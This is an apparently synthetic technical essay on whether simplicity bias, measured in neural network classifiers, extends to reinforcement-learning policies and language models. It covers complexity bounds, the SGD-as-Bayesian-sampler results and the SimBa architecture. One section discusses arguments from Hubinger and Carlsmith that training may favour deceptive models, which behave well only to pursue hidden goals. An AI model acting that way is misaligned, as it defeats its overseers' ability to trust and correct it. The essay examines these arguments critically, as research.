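# Does the simplicity bias found in neural network classifiers carry over to reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents?

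## What was shown for classifiers and what must hold for it to carry over

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. Modern networks have so many weights that a huge number of different input-output functions would fit the training examples perfectly, and nearly all of those functions give useless outputs on any other input. Training mostly doesn't produce those functions, and simplicity bias is one proposed reason. A network with random weights and no training computes simple functions far more often than complex ones. If training preserves that imbalance, it will tend to find simple functions among those that fit, and simple functions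 do well on highly structured data.

The evidence for simplicity bias comes mostly from classifiers, networks that attach a label to an input, such as "odd" to a picture of a handwritten 7. Writers on AI risk have since applied the idea to agents, systems that choose actions step by step, when asking which behaviours, and even which goals, training will produce. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to earn more of a numerical reward, and many now run on large language models. A policy (the rule that gives an agent's action for each observation or history) is a function, as a classifier is, so the step from one to the other looks small, but its actual size depends on what exactly the classifier experiments measured.

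### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gave the argument its present form. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f that the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output.

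The map turns a probability distribution over the weights, usually the one used to initialize the network, into a distribution over functions. This is the function prior P(f), the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. One can picture P(f) as the share of weight space that f occupies.

To claim that this prior favours simple functions, one needs a measure of simplicity that does not come from P(f). The theoretical standard is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A very short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list of results can output a million coin flips. No algorithm computes K, and one can only bound it from above by finding a program that outputs x. Its value also depends on the choice of programming language, but only up to an additive constant.

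Experimenters therefore use stand-ins, chiefly Lempel-Ziv complexity. This method cuts a string into pieces, each the shortest stretch that does not occur earlier in the string, and counts them. Repetitive strings produce fewer, longer pieces than irregular ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the count over forward and backward readings of the string and multiply by log₂ of its length.

The link between probability and complexity is a bound that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 from a classical result called the coding theorem. Feed random inputs into a map, and the probability of getting output x obeys

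P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b)

where K̃ is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. The reasoning behind it is short. If an output comes up with probability P, one can describe it by first describing the map and then giving a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits that picks the output out of the map's list of outputs. A probable output therefore has a short description, provided the map itself takes little describing. Turn that around and a complex output cannot be probable.

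The proviso is the bound's first condition, that the map must be much simpler than its typical output. Neural networks meet it because a short program can read in the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate every input, while a typical yes-or-no function of n binary inputs takes 2^n bits to write down. The map also needs many more inputs than outputs, so that the outputs' probabilities can vary, as well as a large number of outputs and some nonlinearity. Finally, it must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but any practical compressor will score as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this last condition the least understood.

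Even when every condition is met, the bound does not prove that a map is biased, though people often read it that way. A map that produces all its outputs equally often also satisfies the bound. The theory predicts the form a strong bias would take, but experiments are needed to determine whether a map has one.

The bound is also one-sided, so complex outputs have to be rare but simple outputs don't have to be common. For example, the rule "answer yes if an odd number of the inputs are 1" fits in one line of code, but a network without a hidden layer cannot compute it with any weights. Its probability in that network is therefore zero, which is consistent with the bound. Dingle and colleagues do have a statistical result that an output drawn at random will typically lie near the bound on a logarithmic scale. But this doesn't guarantee that a particular simple output chosen in advance will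 lie near it, and arguments about agents tend to concern outputs chosen in advance.

### Seven bits in, one bit out

Valle Pérez and colleagues first looked for the bias in a network with seven binary inputs, a system small enough to count the possible functions. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for the network's answer to each combination, in numerical order. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38.

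The network had two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units each (ReLUs, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged), a single binary output and about two thousand weights. The experimenters checked that it could express almost every possible function. Then they ran the 128 inputs through the network and recorded the string of 128 outputs, each time with new random weights. They did this 10^10 times for one weight distribution and 10^7 times for several others.

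Some functions came up constantly in the ten billion draws, although the same function would practically never have appeared twice if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. They followed Zipf's law, with the function at rank r, counting from the most common, taking a share of 1/(r ln 2^128). This formula fit the data without adjustable parameters, and it gives the most common function a little over 1% of all draws.

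The paper estimates that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude by extending the curve to the end of the list. This is a long extrapolation, since ten billion draws reach only roughly the first hundred million ranks. But the probabilities of the most common functions come from direct counts, and changing the weight distribution hardly changed them.

The experimenters compared each function's frequency in a sample of 10^8 draws with its Lempel-Ziv complexity. Every high-probability function had low complexity. The same pattern appeared when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how often flipping an input flips the output. Networks trained on part of the 128 inputs also predicted the rest well when the target function was simple and badly when it was complex. On random targets, they did no better than guessing.

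I would not expect much stronger evidence for a biased prior than this.

The experimenters measured P(f) directly by counting, and they knew each function's output for every possible input. Neither is possible for a network of practical size.

### Images

For images, the experimenters defined a function more narrowly, as the labels a network gives to 1,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. With two classes there are still 2^1000 possible labellings, so none would recur often enough in a sample to estimate its probability by counting. They therefore drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network and used a Gaussian process to approximate the probability of each resulting labelling. This relies on a theorem that, as a random network's layers become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution,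 which one can calculate from the architecture.

They also used a substitute for complexity, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that have a differently labelled input close by. Labellings with a low ratio had high probability, as the theory predicts. On sets of ten handwritten digits, the Gaussian process estimates closely matched direct counts from real random networks. When they scrambled a growing share of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images, the estimated probability that a random network would produce the labels fell by many orders of magnitude.

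All of this evidence is consistent with the seven-bit result, but it uses a calculated probability instead of a counted one, labels on a sample instead of the whole function, and closeness to a decision boundary instead of compressibility.

### Does gradient descent sample from the prior?

A biased prior matters for trained networks only if the bias survives training. Imagine training by brute force: draw weights at random, discard every draw that gets any training example wrong, and keep the rest. The functions that remain follow the Bayesian posterior. For a function f that fits the training set S,

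P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit, and for any other function the posterior is zero. Among the survivors, then, the relative odds are exactly those of the prior. Nobody trains networks this way, because it would take forever. The open question was whether SGD arrives at functions in similar proportions.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured both how often training produces a given function and that function's posterior probability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images, until it made no mistakes on them. Then they recorded its labels on 100 test images, counting each of the roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings as a different function. They repeated the training a million times from fresh random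 weights and counted how often each function turned up. They estimated the posterior from a million samples of the matching Gaussian process.

The two sets of frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten for functions many orders of magnitude more probable than the average one. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both sets. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations, some of them weaker, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

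This result is striking but limited. The comparison covers only functions common enough to appear in a sample, so how SGD treats the vast remainder is conjecture, as the paper states. The paper also reports that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability can be estimated by multiplying the chances of error on single images. Agreement over 10^30 functions is therefore, to a first approximation, agreement about how hard each of 100 images is. This is still informative, but it is much weaker evidence than the number of functions suggests.

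The details of the optimiser also had some effect on which functions were found. An idealised gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, did not find some functions that SGD found with a combined probability of about a third.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier run a smaller comparison on the seven-bit system, using variants of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero error. The match was close with one variance for the Gaussian process and much worse with a smaller one. They also found that the weights of their trained image networks varied far less than their assumed prior, which they took as a possible sign that SGD adds its own bias towards good solutions.

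Theory offers only partial support. SGD's random batches add noise to each step. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that if this noise were the same everywhere in weight space and equal in all directions, SGD with the right noise level would behave like a physical process known to sample from a posterior. Real gradient noise need not meet those conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first heads for an optimum and then bounces around near it, and shows how to tune that bouncing to approximate a posterior. This result concerns the neighbourhood of one optimum, whereas the claim that Mingard and colleagues tested is about which of many functions SGD reaches in the first place.

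### Turning the bias down

Networks have a biased prior and generalise well, but all these results leave open the possibility that some third property could explain the generalisation. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to vary the simplicity bias. They used the same seven-bit problem and a network with ten layers of width 40, but replaced the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. Increasing the standard deviation of the random weights, σ_w, moves such a network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias weakens as the network enters this regime. In ReLU networks, the same increase has hardly any effect on the bias.

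The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. With σ_w = 1, they did well on simple targets, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the target. With σ_w = 8, they did much worse on the same targets and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Networks with either setting did badly on very complex targets.

The worse network was still strongly biased towards simple functions. At σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were, by the paper's estimate, about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. That was not enough to make a simple function the likely result, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. This is close to what happened at σ_w = 1. If P(f) falls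 even somewhat more slowly, complex functions are more probable in total because there are so many more of them. A random network can therefore compute a complex function nearly every time, even though individual simple functions are more probable than individual complex ones.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues multiplied the measured prior over complexity by a term that depends only on the data. For both values of σ_w, the product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that an SGD variant found. This is evidence that those trends come from the prior rather than from something else that a larger σ_w changes, such as how gradients travel through the layers. They could not do the same calculation for images. Instead, they showed that error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rises with σ_w and with depth, and that the prior over critical sample ratios shifts towards complex labellings, and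 they argued from the resemblance to the small system. They also wrote that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably owes much to biases that come from the optimiser, beyond the simplicity bias at initialisation, which is a reason for caution in applying their result to language models.

More simplicity bias is also not always better. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They use "simplicity bias" in a different sense. They compare how strongly a trained model reacts to coarse image features and to fine detail, and call a model simpler if the coarse features dominate. They strengthened this tendency by smoothing the model's activation functions.

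The best amount of smoothing varied by task and was larger for CIFAR-10 than for iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with more fine detail. For one CLIP model, strong smoothing raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 96.7% but lowered accuracy under a standard attack, which alters pixels slightly to fool the model, from 41% to 27%. These results don't measure the function prior, but they are evidence against assuming that a preference for simplicity, in whatever sense, suits every task equally.

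### Why agents come into it

Evan Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training may well produce a model that behaves as its developers want only because good behaviour in training helps it achieve some other goal. In the part of his argument about simplicity, he divides a model's complexity into that of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between the candidate models. A great many goals could motivate a deceptive model, so a training process that favours simplicity can select the simplest of them, whereas an honest model must have the particular goal its developers intended.

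Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) connects this kind of argument to the classifier evidence. He cites Mingard and colleagues for the view that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling, along with the finding that the prior favours simple functions and the bound that predicts it. He reasons that if all this is accurate, SGD is biased towards simplicity before any reward is involved. He adds that he has not looked into it in depth.

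He also doubts that the advantage for deceptive models is large, because a capable model already has concepts such as "honesty" or "reward" in its world model, and a goal only has to point to one of them. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits, which is a tiny fraction of the size of a trillion-parameter model. Robert Kirk raised a related objection in a comment on Hubinger's post. He argued that a deceptive model must represent the training objective anyway to act as if it were pursuing it, so an honest model could use the same pointer.

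Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how literally one takes the classifier results. As a share of the model's parameters it is nothing. But if the prior really fell as 2^(−K), a difference of 50 bits between two functions would make one of them about 10^15 times likelier than the other. The same quantity is negligible on one reading and overwhelming on the other, so it matters a great deal whether the evidence applies to agents at all. For it to apply, three things have to hold:

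1. The prior over functions is biased, for the networks and outputs that agents use.
2. Training roughly samples from that prior, given the data.
3. The complexity that researchers measured is the complexity of the behaviour one cares about.

The tanh experiment shows that the simplicity bias depends on both the architecture and the weight distribution, and that its strength matters as much as its existence. A result for small ReLU networks therefore does not show whether the same bias holds for a network that controls a robot, or for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Researchers have sampled untrained transformers separately. An agent also produces a sequence of actions in a world that responds to them, and there are far more ways to do that than to label 128 inputs.

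The sampling claim assumes a fixed training set and a clear test of whether a function fits it. Neither condition holds in reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions determine what data it sees and reward comes in degrees. Researchers have other tools for studying which solutions training favours, such as the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearby weights that are almost as good as a solution shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. But agreement on MNIST is not evidence about training on reward.

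Researchers measured the compressibility of a list of labels, or a proxy for it, whereas Hubinger's argument is about the length of the program that a model implements, particularly the part that encodes its goal. The function prior does not distinguish between two internal mechanisms that give the same output on every input, so a difference in goals can affect it only by changing the output on at least one input. A simple policy also need not have a simple goal. For example, always pressing the left-hand button may be the best way to pursue a very complicated goal.

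## The complexity bound applied to policies and text generators

If an agent has seven on-off sensors, two buttons and no memory, and always presses the same button for the same sensor readings, its policy is a list of 128 choices, one for each combination of readings. Valle Pérez and colleagues counted functions of this kind in their seven-bit experiment. A policy network with the same layers as theirs, and weights drawn from the same distribution, has the same prior over functions.

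The result carries over without a new argument, but even here the complexity of the policy can differ from the complexity of what the agent does. The list includes every combination of readings once, whereas the agent may only ever encounter ten of them. The 2^118 policies that choose the same actions for those ten behave identically, so the probability of that behaviour is the sum of their prior probabilities. The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order in which the readings are listed, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, and that order is not a feature of the policy.

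The list gets longer if the agent has memory. It needs 16,384 entries if the agent uses its last two sets of readings, and about two million if it uses the last three. The definitions still apply, but most random policies will appear at most once in a sample, so counting no longer gives a usable estimate of their probabilities.

### Policies that choose at random

Many reinforcement-learning methods train stochastic policies, which give each action a probability and then draw one. For a given set of readings, the network might output a 73.1…% chance of pressing the left button, which is a real number. Apart from degenerate cases, such as a last hidden layer that outputs only zeros, random weights have zero probability of producing any particular list of 128 real numbers. Every policy then has a prior probability of zero, so policies can't be ranked by how probable they are. Probability densities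 don't solve this, because a policy's density depends on whether the policy is written in probabilities or log-odds.

The theory behind the bound also assumes that a map always gives the same output for the same input. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, which applies the bound to genetic mutations. They expect the theory to fail for organisms whose form depends partly on chance. A stochastic policy has to be modified before the bound can apply to it, and there are three obvious ways to do this.

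Replacing the policy with its most likely action for each set of readings gives back a list of 128 choices, for which the prior has already been measured. But this treats a policy that prefers the left button by 51 to 49 the same as one that presses it 99% of the time. It can also change the agent's performance. Suppose the goal lies between two corridor cells that look the same to the agent, with a wall behind each. A policy that goes left 60% of the time will eventually reach the goal from either cell. Its most-likely-action version always goes left, so from the left-hand cell it walks into the wall forever. A bias measured on the most-likely-action version may therefore be weak evidence about the policy that earned the reward.

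Rounding the probabilities keeps more of the policy. With two decimals there are 101^128 possible policies, or about 10^256, which is too many to count by sampling. Halving the rounding increment adds about 128 bits to the description of a typical policy and divides its prior probability by about 2^128, so only comparisons made with the same increment are meaningful. Rounding can also remove small differences that matter over a long episode. A probability of 0.999 rounds to 1.00, but an agent that uses the unrounded probability for 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of taking the rare action at least once.

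The choice of rounding threshold also affects the measured complexity. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, give an example from the logistic map, a one-line formula that mathematicians use to study chaos. Each new number is μx(1−x), where x is the previous number and μ is a fixed setting. They convert each number to a bit, writing 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With μ = 2 the numbers settle at exactly 0.5, so tiny amounts of noise produce almost random bits. The apparent complexity comes from the threshold, since the system itself is nearly constant. A policy whose outputs stay close to a rounding threshold would have the same problem.

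The third repair is to count the random numbers as part of the input. When a computer samples an action, it draws a random number that determines which action it picks. The map from the weights and random numbers to a string of actions is therefore deterministic. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, did this with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a model of prices that drift back towards an average while random shocks move them. They took the shocks as the input and a 40-step record of whether the price was high or low as the output. In a million samples, the probability of a record fell with its complexity roughly as the bound predicts.

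This only works if one draws new random numbers each time. Building a fixed list of random numbers into the map would make every policy deterministic, but the map would then contain as many arbitrary bits as the list, and the bound requires a simple map. A separate problem is that software usually generates its random numbers from a short seed, so over a long enough episode the resulting actions have a much shorter description than any practical compressor can find.

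Counting the random numbers as input seems to me the most faithful of the three fixes, but it gives the probability of a string of actions, not of a policy, and the string and the policy can have very different complexities.

A policy that presses each of two buttons with probability one half, whatever it observes, has a very short description. Over 100 steps, it is equally likely to produce each of the 2^100 possible strings of actions. There are fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can have a complexity below 90 bits. This very simple policy therefore almost always produces strings with a complexity near 100 bits. Conversely, a policy made of 128 arbitrary choices has a complexity of about 128 bits, but if its sensors are stuck on one reading, it will produce a simple string by pressing the same button 100 times.

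For a policy π that ignores its observations, one can put a limit on the complexity of a string x of known length:

K(x) ≤ K(π) + log₂(1/π(x)) + constant

Here π(x) is the probability that the policy produces x. The argument for the original bound still applies, with the policy in place of the map and a codeword of about log₂(1/π(x)) bits. The codeword takes 100 bits for the fair coin and about 8 bits on average for a policy that presses the left button 99% of the time. The two policies are about equally simple, and nearly all the difference in complexity between their strings comes from how random the policies are. A study that finds simple strings of actions may therefore only have found policies with little randomness.

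### From policies to trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of an episode, with every observation and every action in order. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, then

K(trajectory) ≤ K(policy) + K(environment) + K(start state) + K(length) + constant

The proof is a program that contains descriptions of the policy, the environment and the start state. It runs the policy in the environment from that state for the stated number of steps and records what happens. The constant covers the length of the instructions for doing this. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same inequality for the logistic map, with the map's formula in place of the environment and policy.

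The length T usually adds little to the bound, because writing it down takes only about log₂ T bits. If the seven-sensor agent makes a million button presses, their complexity is at most about 128 bits for the policy and 20 for the length, plus whatever the environment, the start state and the constant require. Without that restriction, a million button presses could have a complexity of a million bits. The inequality also implies that a very complex trajectory from a simple start in a simple deterministic environment must come from a complex policy.

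This holds for Kolmogorov complexity but not necessarily for the compressors used to estimate it. For example, the logistic map with μ = 4 and a starting value of 1/3 has a very short description, but Dingle and colleagues note that its output looks random by the Lempel-Ziv measure. An agent with a simple policy in a chaotic environment could produce a trajectory that looks just as complex. If the environment has real randomness, the description must also include the random events. A coin flip at each step can add one bit each time, and these bits would soon outnumber those needed to describe the policy.

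A simple trajectory, however, can come from a complex policy. If the seven-sensor agent gets the same reading throughout an episode and always presses the left button, the trajectory fixes one entry in the list of 128 and leaves the other 127 unspecified. This means 2^127 policies fit the trajectory, and most of them are almost as complex as a policy can be.

Scientists face the same gap in the evidence when they try to infer the laws of a system from recordings. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study systems that can settle into several different long-run patterns depending on where they start. They prove that general-purpose deep learning without suitable built-in assumptions will not, in general, recover the behaviour of the whole system from recordings of only some of these patterns. The paper is about physical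 dynamics rather than policies.

The function prior gives more probability to simpler ways of filling in the missing 127 entries. If training preserves this bias, it would affect what the agent does in states it has never visited. But compressing the trajectory cannot test this, because the trajectory contains no information about those states.

A complicated environment causes a different problem. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the agent past a wall painted with 10,000 random black and white squares, and no button has any effect on the belt. The agent's observations will be the same 10,000 bits whatever its weights are. This sequence has a probability of 1 and a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The bound rules out this combination only if the map is simple, and here the map from weights to observations includes the wall's pattern.

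The remedy is to measure only the complexity that remains once one knows the environment. In the general derivation by Dingle and colleagues, the bound first appears in a conditional form. Applied to a trajectory τ in environment E, with start state s₀ and length T, it becomes

P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ | E, s₀, T) + c)

where K(τ | E, s₀, T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs τ when it can use E, s₀ and T for free. The constant c covers the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights. The derivation is again the one behind the original bound, except that the description of the environment now comes for free. The sequence of painted squares then has a conditional complexity of almost zero, so its high probability is no longer a violation. If the environment and start state are simple, knowing them saves few bits and the original form of the bound works too.

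Dingle and colleagues also show that a complex map can be heavily biased without favoring simple outputs. They multiplied strings of 32 random bits by a fixed 32 × 32 table of random plus and minus ones, then turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was heavily biased. But an output's probability had no relation to its complexity, because it depended on the table's random entries. They also built tables from a single row, shifting it by one place each time. Simplicity bias appeared when that row was very simple and disappeared when it was not.

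However, an intricate environment need not be complex in this sense. In their 2025 study of mutations, Dingle and colleagues found simplicity bias even in a map that simulates in detail how seal teeth grow. They suggest this is because the simulation follows regular biomechanical rules, whereas the entries in a random table follow none. A physics simulator with many moving parts might therefore cause less trouble than a plain maze with thousands of randomly placed walls.

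The same study estimates conditional complexity as K̃(y|x) = K̃(xy) − K̃(x), the compressed size of x followed by y minus the compressed size of x alone. This works well when y repeats parts of x, because a Lempel-Ziv compressor only detects repeated stretches. But a simulator's source code shares few stretches with a record of what happens inside it, so the estimate would count most of the environment's complexity as the agent's. Even on biological maps, this version of the bound usually got the direction of the relationship right but rarely predicted how steeply probability would fall.

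### Text generators

An autoregressive language model takes a context, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. One can treat the model as a stochastic policy whose actions are tokens, in an environment that only appends them to the context. This environment is as simple as it could be, and the prompt is the start state.

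A language model has too many possible contexts for anyone to list its answers to all of them, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did for 128 inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 contexts of just four tokens and about 10^4699 of a thousand. Without such a list, there is no string that represents the whole function and no way to count how often random weights produce it. Researchers could pick a sample of contexts and record the most likely next token for each, much as the image experiments used labels on 1,000 photographs. Studies of generated text instead prompt the model and score the complexity of the string it writes. They therefore measure trajectories and share the limitations of that approach, including that a generated string contains the model's choices in only the few contexts that came up while it was being written.

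Whether the bound is useful depends on which part of this process is random. If an experimenter draws new weights for every string, the frequencies describe what untrained networks tend to produce, and the bound applies because the architecture has a short description. If the experimenter samples many strings from one trained model, the weights are fixed and become part of the map. They may contain billions of bits of information from the training data, so the original bound gives no useful limit. A model that has memorised a long poem can output it with high probability even though the poem is complex, just as the agent on the conveyor belt always sees the same complex wall. The conditional bound, which treats the weights as known, still holds. Neither experiment measures the function prior of a trained model.

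The rule for picking tokens also changes what the experiment measures. Greedy decoding applies the most-likely-action repair at every step by always taking the most likely token, which makes the text a deterministic function of the weights and the prompt. It also encourages repetition. A model reads only a limited number of recent tokens, so if the same full window occurs twice, greedy decoding will repeat everything that followed the first occurrence in an endless loop. Some of the simplicity of greedy text therefore comes from the decoding rule and not from the function. Greedy text can also be very different from what the model typically produces. If the top token has a probability of 51% at every step, ordinary sampling would produce the greedy string of 100 tokens about once in 10^29 attempts.

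Sampling has a setting called temperature. The network gives each token a score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures every token becomes equally likely whatever the weights are.

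Temperature can have a large effect on complexity. For a model with only two tokens that always scores one of them 2 points above the other, the codeword for a typical sample of 100 tokens takes about 13 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 53 bits at 1 and 84 bits at 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a complexity score for generated text means little without the temperature.

The experiments by Hamzi and Dingle offer an analogy but not a direct test, because they added noise to the numbers in the logistic map instead of sampling from a distribution. With μ = 1 and no noise, the numbers fall towards zero and the output is a string of zeros. With moderate noise, many different strings appeared, and the simpler ones tended to be more probable. Hamzi and Dingle expected very strong noise to make all strings about equally likely, which would remove the bias. Only the noise changed,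 while the formula and its setting stayed fixed, so a language model's plot of probability against complexity could similarly change with temperature alone.

### The bound holds without any bias

The conditional bound covers policies, trajectories and generated text, but it does not imply that they all favour simple outputs, as a small sampler shows. The original bound did not imply a preference for simple outputs either.

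The sampler makes each output bit from three random bits by taking the first and flipping it if the other two are both 1. The output bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. From 300 random bits the sampler produces a 100-bit string, and each possible string comes from exactly 2^200 inputs. The rule is short and nonlinear, there are many more inputs than outputs, the number of outputs is very large, and the outputs are not pseudorandom. The sampler therefore meets every condition that Dingle and colleagues list for simplicity bias, yet all its outputs have the same probability, 2^(−100).

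A generator that picks 100-bit strings uniformly at random satisfies the bound P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c). Any 100-bit string has a complexity K(x) of at most 100 plus a constant c, because a program can contain the string and print it. The bound is therefore at least 2^(−100) for every x, and each string has a probability of exactly 2^(−100). For a string of 100 zeros, the bound is much higher than the actual probability, which is allowed because the bound is only an upper limit.

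Checking whether typical outputs lie near the bound would not help. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) shows that outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. The uniform sampler also passes this test, because nearly all its outputs have a complexity of about 100 bits and a probability of 2^(−100), which puts them at the bound.

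Such maps need not be contrived. In their logistic-map study, Dingle and colleagues found clear simplicity bias in 25-bit strings when they drew μ at random from its whole range. When they fixed μ at 4, the same formula gave a roughly uniform distribution with no simplicity bias. The doubling map, which doubles a number and drops the whole part, is even simpler and also has no bias. Dingle and colleagues explain that a map can favour simple outputs only if it loses much of the information in its random inputs, and doubling a random number loses very little. A network might lose much of the information in its random weights, but how much it loses depends on the architecture and the distribution of weights, and the bound does not determine it.

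So one has to measure the bias. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities should exceed the number of possible outputs. But the random-table experiment shows that unequal probabilities are not enough, so one must also check whether the probable outputs are the simple ones.

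For long strings that never recur, an easier test is to compare their average complexity with that of random strings. In the logistic-map study, the average was 3.4 bits when μ was drawn from its whole range and 16.4 bits when μ was fixed at 4, compared with 16.2 bits for random strings. For a language model, uniformly random strings would be too easy a comparison, because even a model that ignores its context and picks the same token 90% of the time writes simpler strings than a uniform sampler. A fairer baseline would pick each token independently, using the model's token frequencies.

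Even a well-established simplicity bias may not reliably predict which of two particular behaviours is more probable. Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how often the simpler of two outputs was the more probable one, guessing at random when their complexities were equal. For a finite state transducer, a simple machine that reads one string of bits and writes another, this method was right 79% of the time when the machine had generated both strings from random inputs. It was right 63% of the time when they picked the strings uniformly from all possible outputs, compared with 50% for pure guessing. An honest and a deceptive agent are two candidates chosen in advance, so the 63% figure is probably the better guide to how well a difference in complexity predicts which is more probable.

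## Measured simplicity of reinforcement-learning networks and of successful policies

In image recognition and language modelling, larger networks usually do better, but the plain networks common in reinforcement learning often get worse as they grow. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to overfitting, which means fitting details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. It proposes an architecture that computes simpler functions before training starts. It also scores architectures for this property and compares the scores with agents' returns, in a direct attempt to extend the classifier argument to agents.

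### A score for untrained networks

To score an architecture, Lee and colleagues draw random initial weights and feed the network a 300-by-300 grid of points across two input dimensions. The network returns one number per point, so the results form a greyscale image. A Fourier transform breaks this image into waves of different frequencies. A function that changes slowly across the grid consists mostly of low-frequency waves, and abrupt changes add high-frequency ones. The procedure comes from earlier work by Damien Teney and colleagues on untrained networks.

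The complexity of a function f is its average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

c(f) = Σ f̃(k)·k / Σ f̃(k)

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The architecture's score is the average of 1/c over 100 random draws of the weights, so a higher score means simpler functions. For example, a function made of two equally strong waves with frequencies 1 and 9 has a complexity c of 5, so its 1/c is 0.2. As printed, the formula also counts a constant offset as a wave of frequency 0. Adding an offset four times as strong as the two waves together lowers the complexity from 5 to 1 without changing the function's shape.

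Lee and colleagues call this score a measure of simplicity bias. It measures how complex an architecture's random functions are on average but doesn't compare the probabilities of individual functions, so it doesn't measure the bias of the function prior. An architecture that mostly computes complex functions, like the tanh networks with large random weights, could get a low score and still have a strongly biased prior.

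Lee and colleagues want to measure how complex a network's function is after training, and they define their score that way in their appendix. They then measure untrained networks instead, because an agent's data keep changing as it learns, which makes trained networks hard to compare. To justify the substitution, they cite studies that link a network's initial complexity to what it later learns, including the one by Valle Pérez and colleagues, who trained their networks on fixed data. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the link also holds for reward-trained networks.

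### SimBa's returns

SimBa adds three components to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers:

1. A running normalisation subtracts the average seen so far from each number in the observation and divides the result by the standard deviation seen so far.
2. Residual blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, so a signal can pass straight through the network unless a block changes it. Each block first applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard mean and spread.
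3. A last layer normalisation rescales the activations before the output.

The main tests used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that predicts the return following an action. They used the seven hardest tasks that Lee and colleagues took from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics simulations. A simulated humanoid or dog has to stand, walk, trot or run. The dog's policy receives 223 numbers at each step and outputs 38.

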